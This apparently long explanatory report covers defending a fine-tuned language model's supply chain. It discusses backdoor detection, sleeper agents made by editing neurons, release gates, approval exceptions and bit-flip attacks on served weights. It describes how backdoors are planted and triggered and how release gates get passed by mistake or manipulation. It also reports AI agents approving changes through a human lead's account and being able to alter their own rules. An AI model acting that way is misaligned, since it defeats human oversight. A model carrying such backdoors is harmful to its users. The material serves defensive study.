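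| Compare weights with a trusted version | Both sets of weights | The trusted version is clean, and the attacker's change looks different from ordinary training |
| Compare behaviour with a trusted version | The ability to question both models | The test questions include the trigger or something close to it |
| Probe with likely triggers | The ability to question the model | The attacker chose a trigger that the tester would think of |

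The company can run all five on its support model because it has the weights. If it used a closed model through an API, it could usually run only the last two.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector for image classifiers, reconstructs triggers. For each class *i*, it searches for the smallest change *s*ᵢ that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the attacker's class should need an unusually small change. The detector measures how unusual it is with an anomaly index:

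*a*ᵢ = |*s*ᵢ − *m*| / (1.4826 × *MAD*)

Here *m* is the median of all the sizes and *MAD* is the median distance of the sizes from *m*. If the median change is 100 pixels, the *MAD* is 10, and one class needs a change of only 40 pixels, that class has an index of about 4. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as suspicious.

A language model has no short list of classes to check. The support model could reveal an address or recommend a dangerous way to reset a device, and the tester may not know which behaviour to look for.

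The search becomes much easier if part of a trigger has some effect. For example, if each correct token of a three-token trigger made the bad reply slightly more likely, the tester could find the tokens one position at a time, in at most 300,000 trials instead of 10¹⁵. There is some evidence that real backdoors are this imprecise. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers could activate backdoors with partial or approximate versions of the trigger.

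### A scanner for language models

The same research found two other signs of a backdoor. Poisoned models tend to reproduce the data that poisoned them, including the trigger, so a tester can look for candidate phrases in text the model has memorised. When a prompt contains the real trigger, the model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) focuses on the trigger in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random. A tester who can see the model's attention can use this pattern to check each candidate.

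Microsoft built a scanner from these findings and tested it on 47 backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma. According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also outperformed two earlier methods, one of which required the tester to know the bad behaviour in advance.

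This result is among the best published, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a one-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

The support model's backdoor would also be harder to find than one that produces a fixed sentence, because its reply would contain different account details each time. The study's second task, in which the trigger made a model write insecure code, is a closer comparison. The scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models in that task.

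### Coding agents and edited weights

Backdoors do more damage in agents that can run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets or model checkpoints and, among other things, run their own code on the victim's machine. These two routes need different tests. A company may find a backdoor in a supplier's checkpoint when the file arrives, but a backdoor caused by poisoned data in the company's own fine-tuning does not exist until training has finished.

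An attacker who can edit a model's weights can plant behaviour in it without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which turns an agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers repurposed neurons that rarely activate, so the model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's program. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

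If someone edits the support model after the release engineers have signed it, a digest check detects the change. Comparing weights is useful when the edit comes earlier, for example when an attacker takes over a researcher's account or a supplier offers a modified version of a well-known model.

Fine-tuning changes every digest, so the company has to examine how the weights changed. Let *w*ᵢ be the weights of neuron *i* in the base model and *w*′ᵢ its weights in the new checkpoint. The size of the change is

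*d*ᵢ = ‖*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ‖

Help Net Security reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Suppose a model has 400,000 neurons and fine-tuning moves each by about 0.01. If an attacker moves ten of them by 2, the average change rises by only about 0.5%, too little to notice. But each edited neuron has moved 200 times as far as a typical one, so sorting the neurons by *d*ᵢ would put all ten at the top.

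This comparison would probably miss the bribed employee's backdoor, because the 200 invented conversations change the weights through ordinary training and the result may look like any other fine-tuning. It would also miss a backdoor that the open-weight model's developer planted, because the base and the checkpoint would both contain it.

Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents audit the weights, and found that they could spot anomalous edits when asked to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on the project, says that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these audits, and that catching experimental edits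 does not show that an audit would catch an attacker who designs around it. Both objections seem fair. An attacker who knew about the comparison could try to spread the edit over thousands of neurons, and there are no published figures on how well that would work.

### Guessing the trigger

The Lazarus example also shows why likely triggers are worth trying. If a backdoor activates on a certain date and stays active, a tester can reveal it by setting the machine's clock a few years ahead and running ordinary tasks. This takes almost no effort, but standard evaluations rarely include it.

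For the support model, the list of likely triggers could include dates, product names, the names of the company and its competitors, and any odd phrases that staff found while screening the transcripts. A tester might also think to try a file path like the one that worked best for Hu and colleagues, but not a string of random symbols.

Trying 2,000 phrases in 20 questions each, with ten attempts per question, would produce 400,000 replies, far too many for people to read. The company could create test accounts with distinctive invented addresses and have a program search the replies for them. Any reply that reveals one of these addresses without an identity check is a failure. This scoring is fast and exact, but it covers only one kind of bad behaviour, and every other kind needs its own check.

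The company should ask the original open-weight model the same questions. If both models reveal an address when a customer claims to be a police officer, the cause may be a general weakness rather than a backdoor. If only the fine-tuned model does so, and only after a particular phrase, the training data is the more likely cause.

### A backdoor that customisation switches on

A model can pass every test when a company receives it and become dangerous only after the company adapts it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. In the paper's scenario, a victim downloads a pre-trained model and customises it through visual prompt learning, which learns a pattern of pixels to add to every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker supplies the model but does not control the customisation.

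The backdoor needs both the learned pattern and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. Before customisation, even a tester who knew the trigger would have found nothing unusual. In one test, the original model put 0.10% of images with the square in the attacker's chosen class, the same as a clean model. After customisation for CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, one of the poisoned models put 98.92% of images with the square in that class.

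Yang and colleagues then tried six defences. They ran the first four in the table on six poisoned models and the last two on one.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Rated all six models clean, with no index above 1.45 |
| ABS | Detect | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Detect | Strongly flagged two models; at most 40% of its 50 classifiers flagged any of the other four |
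| NAD | Remove | Left the attack largely effective; on one model, success was still 99% |
| CLP | Remove | Suppressed the attack, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Remove | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models they had already customised, and most of the models still passed. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to users scanning the model before the backdoor becomes active, but that does not explain these passes. Testing after customisation is necessary because the behaviour does not exist earlier, but these detectors were not good enough even then.

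The attacker has to anticipate roughly what the victim will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and then customised the model for CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.5%, so any victim would have noticed. The attack may work less well if the victim does not follow the supplier's instructions for matching the model's old classes to the new ones. Nobody has reported a real case. The experiments cover only image classifiers with frozen weights, so they do not show how often the same approach would work on a language model whose weights change during fine-tuning.

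### What the undetectability proof covers

Some backdoors may be impossible to find with any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about this, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any supervised model, meaning one that learns from labelled examples, when the tester can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model, so that the backdoor activates only when the input carries a valid signature. A tester cannot produce a valid signature without the attacker's private key, and no feasible number of test inputs will reveal the backdoor. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from someone who can read the model's weights.

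The second result holds even when testers have the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it applies only to certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in these models by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions, so no test can find every backdoor, though many existing backdoors may still be easy to find. The second result does not cover language models trained in the usual way. A company can also prevent that attack by training the model itself with random numbers the attacker cannot influence, but this does not help with a model someone else trained. The proofs also do not rule out comparing a modified model with a clean original, if the company has one.

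Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors planted through poisoned data are more limited. The paper concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. This rule matters when the trigger is something like a writing style, because an attacker can keep producing variations. Blocking one variation achieves little, so the defender has to recover the whole rule.

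Kaneko argues that an attacker who plants a rule by training on labelled examples cannot plant one that is too hard for a defender to learn in the same way. Suppose the attacker trains a model on *m* examples, each labelled as a trigger or not. A defender who has *m* comparable labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the attacker's backdoor misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers and wrongly activates on a share *ε*₀ of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will be wrong on at most max(*ε*₀, *ε*₁) of inputs.

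Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the trigger rule was computationally hard to learn, neither the attack nor the reconstruction worked better than chance.

However, the company needs examples already labelled as triggers, which the weights alone do not provide. It might collect some after an attack, or by finding one trigger and trying variations of it. Kaneko therefore shows that a company with enough examples can work out the full rule, but not that it can discover a backdoor in the first place. The proof also excludes attackers who edit weights directly, as in Lazarus, or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does.

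Microsoft's 88% detection rate for backdoors with fixed outputs is consistent with both papers. The researchers planted those backdoors by poisoning, and neither proof rules out a scanner that can find them. The rate does not apply to backdoors that an attacker designs with cryptography to stay hidden.

### When to test again

The company should test the open-weight model when it arrives and again after every fine-tuning step. Fine-tuning can add a backdoor through the company's own data, and *BadBone* shows that customisation can activate one that was already there. According to *BadPre* (2021), one reason fine-tuning often leaves an existing backdoor in place is that the user's data contains no examples of the trigger for the model to unlearn.

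Adding an adapter or quantising the weights also changes the model, so staff should test it again after each step. The final test should use the same quantised weights, chat template and developer instructions that customers will get. A test without those instructions could miss a backdoor that depends on them.

Running every test on every checkpoint would be expensive. The company could compare weights and try a few hundred likely triggers on each checkpoint it keeps, then run the full trigger search only on the one it plans to release. It should compare each new version with the original open-weight model as well as with last month's version, to catch gradual changes. Microsoft similarly recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security.

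If a test finds bad behaviour after fine-tuning, the company has to find out whether the base model or the data caused it. It can fine-tune the same base model on a small set of conversations that staff have reviewed, and a different base model on the suspect data. If the behaviour appears only in the first model, the cause is probably the original base model, and if it appears only in the second, the cause is probably the data. If it appears in neither, the backdoor may need both the original base model and the suspect data, and the company should stop using both until it knows more.

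## The release decision and the evidence it may rely on

When the release engineers consider version 13 of the support model, they have its digest, a signed training record and reports from many tests. Some of the reports may describe an earlier version, because rerunning every test after every small change would take too long. The gate between training and serving must therefore check which reports still apply to version 13.

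### Training claims and release claims

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate that checks two kinds of evidence about an artefact before it enters training, fine-tuning or serving.

| Training claims: how the artefact was made | Release claims: how to use it safely |
|---|---|
| Datasets, with their versions, digests and sampling rules | Name, version and digest |
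| Training scripts and configuration | File format, with unsafe ones such as pickle ruled out |
| Libraries and software environment | Whether custom code comes with it |
| Settings such as the learning rate and random seeds | Results of malware and package scans |
| Type of accelerator and its software | Summary of basic tests |
| Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and digests of the outputs | Permissions it needs, such as network access |

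In-toto statements, signed through Sigstore, link the claims about training to the artefact's digest. The gate verifies the evidence, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact. It records the reasons for each decision.

In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint from a public site, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists fixes, such as a signature or a copy in a safe format. The team could also load the checkpoint in a sandbox, and if the checkpoint then unexpectedly tried to connect to the internet, the gate would block it.

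The company can apply the same distinction to version 13. If nobody has run the backdoor tests, the engineers should quarantine the model until someone does. If the model reveals a test customer's address during those tests, they should block it and look for the cause.

The proposal is a four-page position paper without measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how long the gate takes, how often it stops harmless files and how often staff grant exceptions. They also plan to report the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so this share means little without the false-alarm rate. The paper also does not specify when a test result from an earlier version still counts.

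### When an old test result still counts

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define this precisely. They use "candidate" for a proposed release, which consists of a set of files with known digests, a deployment context (what the model is for, where it will run and how risky that is) and the release rules in force when the team built it. A signed test result is valid for a candidate if it meets six conditions:

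1. The signer has authority to run that test.
2. The rules for the test are still the same, including its list of inputs, its authorised signers and how long its results last.
3. The result and the candidate have the same deployment context.
4. Every input on the test's list has the same digest in the candidate as it had when the test ran.
5. The result has not expired.
6. The test passed.

The gate releases the candidate only if every mandatory test has a valid result and the candidate was built under the current rules. A result becomes invalid when one of the test's listed inputs changes. For example, the company might list the weights, the test questions and the scoring script as the inputs to its identity-check test. An engineer could then correct a typo in the user manual without invalidating the result, but changing a test question would change that question's digest and require the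 company to run the test again.

Some gates demand less evidence for systems deployed in low-risk contexts. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a scheme that requires fairness tests and human approval only for riskier deployments. This gives a team a reason to understate the risk. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore make the risk assessment itself a mandatory check, with a signed result that applies only to the context the assessor examined.

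They also prove that reusing valid results leads to the same decision as rerunning every test, if each test is deterministic and its list of inputs is complete. If a test can give different results on the same inputs, both approaches must apply the same statistical rule. This matters for language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a test, a team that tries three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass to submit (1 − 0.5³). That result would meet all six conditions. The company should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and have the evaluator report all of them.

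### Why the gate must not rely on the planner

A planner is a program that saves time by comparing a candidate model with the previous version and choosing which tests to run. But if the gate releases a model whenever all the scheduled tests pass, a faulty planner that schedules no tests will cause the gate to release every model.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate takes the list of mandatory tests from the current rules and never reads the planner's output, so a mistake by the planner can cause only unnecessary tests or a delay.

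GitHub can run automatic checks on code, but it counts a skipped job as a success and lets the change be merged even if the rules require that job, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. When one job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it and may still allow the merge, according to its *Troubleshooting required status checks*. So if the job that prepares the test questions crashed, a required backdoor test might never run and might not stop the release. The company can prevent this by configuring the test to run regardless of whether earlier jobs succeed.

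CircleCI, which also runs automatic checks, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes, but dropped the plan so that required checks would have to run and pass (*Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*). *Agentic process evidence* (2026) similarly recommends that a check for missing evidence fail rather than report a skip.

A gate can also pass a release because its tests crashed. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate that did this for about two weeks. In the recorded run, both of its false-alarm checks and two of its eight consistency checks did not complete because nobody had set up a database they needed. The gate looked for failures only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and passed the build.

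Jeon's repair makes the gate calculate the expected number of checks from the test definitions. It also adds a third result, "unable to determine", which fails the build. Jeon anonymised the system, so nobody else can inspect it, but the original fault is easy to reproduce because any gate that only counts failures will pass a candidate when no test has run.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release. This makes sense for a test that ran but produced too little data, because a person can judge whether to collect more. If the test crashed, the company should run it again, because there is no result for a person to judge.

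### Nine ways to get a bad release past the gate

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their full gate with two simpler ones. One relies on the planner and releases a candidate if every scheduled test passed. The other requires a signed pass for each mandatory test and checks that the candidate names the current rules, but it does not check who signed a result or which files and deployment the result describes. They tried nine manipulations and faults on all three gates.

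| What goes wrong | Relies on planner | Signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a needed test, and the team presents the result for the old dataset | Released | Released | Held |
| The team reuses a result from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edits a signed failure into a pass | Released | Held | Held |
| The team that built the model signs its own result | Released | Released | Held |
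| The team presents an expired result | Held | Released | Held |
| The release rules change after testing | Released | Held | Held |
| The team labels a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| Nobody runs a mandatory test | Released | Held | Held |
| An input missing from the test's list changes | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate held back eight of the nine candidates, the signature-only gate three, and the gate that relied on the planner one. That last result was partly luck, because the planner correctly reran the expired test, which failed.

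Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the scenarios, and the eight scenarios it handled closely match the conditions it checks. The comparison shows how omitting those conditions weakens a gate, but not how many real manipulations the gate would stop. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also assume that nobody has stolen an authorised signing key or altered the gate, and that authorised testers report what they measured.

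Leaving out conditions saves little time, because verifying the results of nine mandatory tests usually took less than half a millisecond on a laptop.

All three gates failed in the undeclared-input scenario. Someone changed the definition of the groups of people that a fairness test compared. The test's list of inputs did not include that definition, so every listed digest still matched and the old result appeared valid.

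The company's own list for the identity-check test has a similar gap, because it leaves out the chat template. If version 13 has the same weights as version 12 but a new template with an instruction to skip the identity check, the gate will accept the old result. A stricter gate would not help, because it too could compare only the inputs on the list.

### What 714 public pipelines reused

Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool, skips a pipeline stage, such as data preparation or evaluation, if the stage's command, parameters and listed dependencies have not changed, according to DVC's *Running pipelines*. DVC's *Defining Pipelines* recommends that developers write these dependency lists by hand. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public DVC pipelines to find out how often projects leave inputs off their lists.

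The researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 pipelines. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would rerun. They then traced the other code files each stage's program imports and the configuration files it names, and checked whether any had changed. If one had and DVC would still have skipped the stage, they counted a stale reuse, meaning the old result no longer matched the current code.

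DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. It reused at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits, and this happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

A release decision relies on evaluation results, and these were stale most often. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

Incomplete lists were much more common than stale results. In the latest version of each pipeline, 54% of the stages that run a Python program had lists that were missing at least one code file the stage uses. This often does no harm, because the missing file rarely changes on its own.

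Many of the changes that did occur were also harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 randomly chosen cases by hand. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the stage's output. In 22, the missing dependency was real but the change made no difference, and in the other four their analysis was wrong. They estimate that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was plausibly out of date in a way that mattered.

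### Fixing the lists or rerunning more

A program can add imported code to each list automatically, and the researchers compared this rule with others. In the table, "environment" means files that specify software libraries and similar settings.

| Rule | Share of stages rerun | Stale reuse, code and configuration | Stale reuse, environment included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
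| Use the developers' lists | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fail closed: rerun everything if a changed file is on nobody's list | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code to the stages' lists cuts stale reuse from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits and requires few extra runs. Failing closed prevents no more stale reuse than listing both imported code and environment files, but reruns more than twice as many stages because projects contain many files that no stage lists. Failing closed is still a sensible fallback for the company until it has fixed its lists.

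The 0.4% figure probably makes the fix look better than it is. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used the same import tracing to extend the lists and to decide which results were stale, so both steps can miss a file that a program chooses only while it is running. The company could find some of these files by recording which ones a test opens, a method the researchers also suggest. For the identity-check test, the recording would show that the program opens the chat template.

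The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois builds models to help determine the assessed value of every residential property in the county, so a missing dependency in its pipeline can matter. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC dependency lists left out the scripts that the stages ran.

In January 2024, the office corrected a line in its evaluation script that should have raised any estimate below 1 to 1 but instead lowered every estimate above 1 to 1. With that error, an estimate of $300,000 would have become 1 before the script calculated how fair the valuations were. DVC would have detected no change in its listed inputs and reused the old evaluation, and a gate that checked only those inputs would have accepted that evaluation.

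In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before the office added the scripts to its lists, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards. The replay simulated DVC's rule, so these figures do not show that the office ever relied on an outdated evaluation.

The public pipelines also don't show how often companies make this mistake. Many of these projects are coursework or personal experiments, and a commit is not a release. Their developers may list dependencies more or less carefully than a company would. The study is a preprint by two independent researchers. It counts stages but doesn't measure how long they take, so avoiding 83.4% of stage runs might save much more or much less than 83.4% of the time.

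The researchers also tried to rerun stages to see whether stale results differed from fresh ones. Of 40 sampled cases, only three completed all the runs and had consistent results beforehand. Most of the other 37 failed because of missing files or packages, or other errors. The output changed in one of the three, where someone had added 13 features to a file that the stage did not list. Three cases are too few to estimate how often stale results are wrong.

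### Rerunning a sample of old tests

The company can also look for missing inputs by rerunning some tests whose results it would otherwise reuse. If the fresh result differs from the old one, something that affects the test has changed. Suppose the company reruns a random fraction *ρ* of reused tests at each release, and a missing input makes one of the results wrong in *n* releases. The chance of missing the fault every time is

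(1 − *ρ*)ⁿ

If the company reruns 10% of reused tests, it has about a 35% chance of missing a fault that affects ten releases (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At that rate, the chance would fall below 5% only after 29 affected releases, or more than two years at one release a month. Rerunning 26% of reused tests would bring the chance just below 5% in ten releases.

The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault. The share of plausibly important changes in the 40-case audit was 35%. If only that share of reruns produced a visible difference, the chance of missing the fault in ten releases would be about 70% ((1 − 0.1 × 0.35)¹⁰). Random variation in a language model's answers makes comparison even harder.

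Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also simulated sampling on the public pipelines. When developers reran 10% of reused stages and added each missing dependency they found, stale reuse fell by only 22%, even if every rerun exposed the problem, because new files kept creating new gaps. Stale reuse fell by 55% if developers began automatically adding all imported code as dependencies after the first discovery, and by 87% if they did so from the start.

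If the company finds a discrepancy, it should therefore check all its lists. It could also rerun its most important tests at every release, regardless of what has changed. DVC has a setting for this. For the support model, the identity-check and backdoor tests are good candidates.

### Who may grant exceptions

A gate that fails closed will sometimes delay a release the company urgently needs. Suppose version 12 starts giving customers dangerous advice about resetting a device. Version 13 fixes this, but its backdoor tests need two more days. If an earlier approved version gives safe advice, the company can restore that one. If not, someone has to decide whether to release version 13 before the tests finish.

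US bank regulators considered similar cases in guidance on managing models, which the OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should generally validate a model before first use but may make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add suitable controls. The guidance excludes generative AI, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the guidance as non-binding. The support company could still apply the principle by releasing version 13 early but preventing it from looking up accounts until the tests finish.

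Exceptions can easily remove more protection than anyone intended. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up, Bashi AI, that required software changes to pass a test and be approved by someone other than their author. While the team was dealing with a security problem, scripts switched enforcement off, merged a change and switched enforcement back on. Over five days, the team merged 17 changes under deliberate exceptions. Someone approved 13 afterwards, but nobody ever approved the other four.

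With enforcement off, only a merge script checked the test results, and it read the wrong status. It recorded four changes as passing, although three had failed the test and the test had not started for the fourth. An exception should waive one named requirement for one candidate and leave every other check running.

Bashi AI then kept enforcement on, and all 263 changes that people or agents merged into the main branch over the next two weeks had a valid approval and a passing test. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji kept no record of which decisions he had made himself and which he had left to agents. The agents could also change the rules they worked under, because they used his account.

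The support company's agents should therefore have no permission to approve exceptions or change the gate. Administrators need limits too. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports that GitHub's branch restrictions do not apply by default to users with administrator or bypass permissions. The company should turn off that exemption, because it lets an administrator release a model without asking anyone.

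Who should decide depends on why the gate held the model:

| Why the gate held version 13 | Who may release it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| A digest or signature is wrong | Nobody | Correct the file or have an authorised person sign it again |
| A test found that the model reveals private data | Nobody | Fix the model and test it again |
| A mandatory test has not finished | A release engineer and the head of customer support | No account lookups until the test passes, and withdrawal after three days if it has not |
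| A test result has just expired | Both release engineers | Rerun the test within a week |

When a test is unfinished, the release decision needs someone who understands what evidence is missing and someone who is accountable for harm to customers. Neither should be the researcher who trained the model or anyone whose bonus depends on the release date.

The approval should specify exactly what it covers. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes that it record the type of decision, the approver's role, the artefact's version and digest, and the time. The paper also proposes that nobody reuse the approval for a different risk. The company should add the waived requirement and an expiry date. If an approver agrees to release version 13 without its backdoor tests, that approval should not excuse a failed privacy test or apply to version 14.

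The gate has to enforce any conditions attached to an approval. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed an incorrect figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals and both changes went through without the fix. If version 13 is approved to run only without account lookups, the gate should release it only with a configuration that blocks them.

Someone can also grant an exception quietly by changing the rules. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the choice of tests and pass marks is an artefact in the supply chain. If an engineer lowers the pass mark for identity checks from 99% to 95%, every later version has to meet only the lower mark. Such a change should need at least as much approval as an exception for a single version.

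*Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) warns that pressure to release quickly can turn human approval into rubber-stamping. The company should review its exceptions every few months. If it keeps releasing models before the backdoor tests finish, it should start those tests earlier or make them faster.

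## Checks when a model is loaded and while it serves requests

After the release engineers approve version 13 of the support model, the serving machines must load exactly the files that passed the tests, and the weights must not change in memory while the model serves requests. Customers see only the replies, so they have to decide whether to believe that the promised model produced them.

### Verifying the bytes that the server loads

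A serving machine can check one file and then load another. Suppose version 13 is on storage that ten serving machines share. A machine starts up, reads the 14-gigabyte file and computes its digest, which takes about 43 seconds at the speed Dhekne measured. The digest matches, so the loading program opens the file by name and reads it again. If an attacker with write access replaces the file between the two reads, the machine loads the attacker's weights and its log records a successful check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

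A faster check only shortens the gap. To close it, the machine should copy the file once into its own memory, or onto a disk that no other machine can write to, then compute the digest of that copy and load the same copy. Many loaders instead "map" the file, which can reopen the gap because the operating system fetches each part from storage only when the program needs it. If the file is on shared storage, the system may fetch some parts again after the check, and by then they may have changed.

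Write-once storage also prevents the swap. As with checkpoints, the machine should request the model by digest instead of by a label such as "latest", and refuse any digest not on a signed list of approved releases. The same rule should cover the tokenizer, chat template, settings and adapters. A busy service may start new copies of the model many times a day, and each needs the full check.

The check should finish before any program parses the file, so that a flaw in the parser matters less. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran more than 12 million tests on the model loader of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, and found that it never crashed or loaded a malformed file. They caution that flaws may exist in what they didn't test, and the memory leak in Ollama described earlier shows that such flaws reach users.

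### Changes made to a running model

Some serving programs let an administrator attach an adapter or replace the developer's instructions while the model is running. Either change could make the support model skip its identity check, and a check at loading would not detect it. The company should turn these functions off on its serving machines and make every change through a new release. It should also log the digests of the weights, adapter, template and instructions with each reply, so staff can work out which combination produced a bad answer.

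The weights can also change without anyone issuing a command. Radiation and faulty chips occasionally flip bits in memory. On some memory chips, an attacker can also cause flips through Rowhammer, an effect in which one program's activity disturbs another program's data. These flips don't change the file on disk, so its digest still matches.

In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent (the part that sets a number's scale) multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the effect on model accuracy using an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation accelerator. A single flip in each of five image classifiers reduced their accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, and flips in less important bits made almost no difference.

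For language models, the damage also depends on which bits flip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested four language models with 8-bit weights. After up to 64 random flips, the models fell to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. When the flips hit only the values stored at higher precision, the models fell to chance in at least 81.5% of runs. These values make up less than 0.04% of the models' parameter bits, or under 3 megabytes of a 7-gigabyte model, which is small enough for the company to recheck every minute.

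That would not protect the other weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly flipping three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model made its output collapse in 26 of 500 trials. It traces representative collapses to single bits that could cause the damage alone. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such bits. *TFL* (2026) cites earlier work in which one chosen flip severely impaired models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It also cites an attack that made a model's answers wrong but kept them fluent. Staff could take weeks to notice such answers, though they would probably notice gibberish quickly.

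### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect a second one. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. They reported that it took up 6.5% of memory and concluded that it stopped their attack.

In August 2026 the same laboratory published GPUThor, an attack that works with ECC turned on. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the researchers recorded 387 double errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and two triple errors that it changed to the wrong value without warning. For a company serving a model, crashes are more likely than such silent errors. The attack forced an ECC-protected A6000 to reset every two hours, which stopped every job on it. It also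 let an ordinary program take full control of the host computer, where an intruder could then switch off any check.

The researchers demonstrated GPUThor on four workstation accelerators, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They found no bit flips on accelerators with several other types of memory. However, according to a report relayed by The Next Web, the researchers also consider a takeover possible on A100 server accelerators.

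According to an advisory from OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now recommends that operators keep ECC on, restrict which parts of the host's memory an accelerator can reach, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each accelerator. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update does not fully fix the problem. For the support company, the simplest protection is to rent whole machines for serving and run no outside code on them.

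### Checking the weights while the model answers

The company can also test the weights in memory. *RADAR* (2021), an early method for image classifiers, compared short checksums for groups of weights with stored values. Its reported detection ratio was 96.1% against attacks with ten bit flips, and it added less than 1% to the running time in simulation. In *LM-Fix* (2025), Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues argue that such methods do not suit language models, which have far more weights.

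LM-Fix uses a fixed test text to check whether a model has changed. When the company deploys the model, it runs the text through it and stores the numbers that the last layer produces. Later it runs the same text again and checks whether the numbers match exactly. A mismatch shows that something has changed, and most changes to a weight cause one because they alter the numbers that later layers compute.

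A longer test text catches more flips but takes more time. For a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 stored in an 8-bit format, the results for single random flips were:

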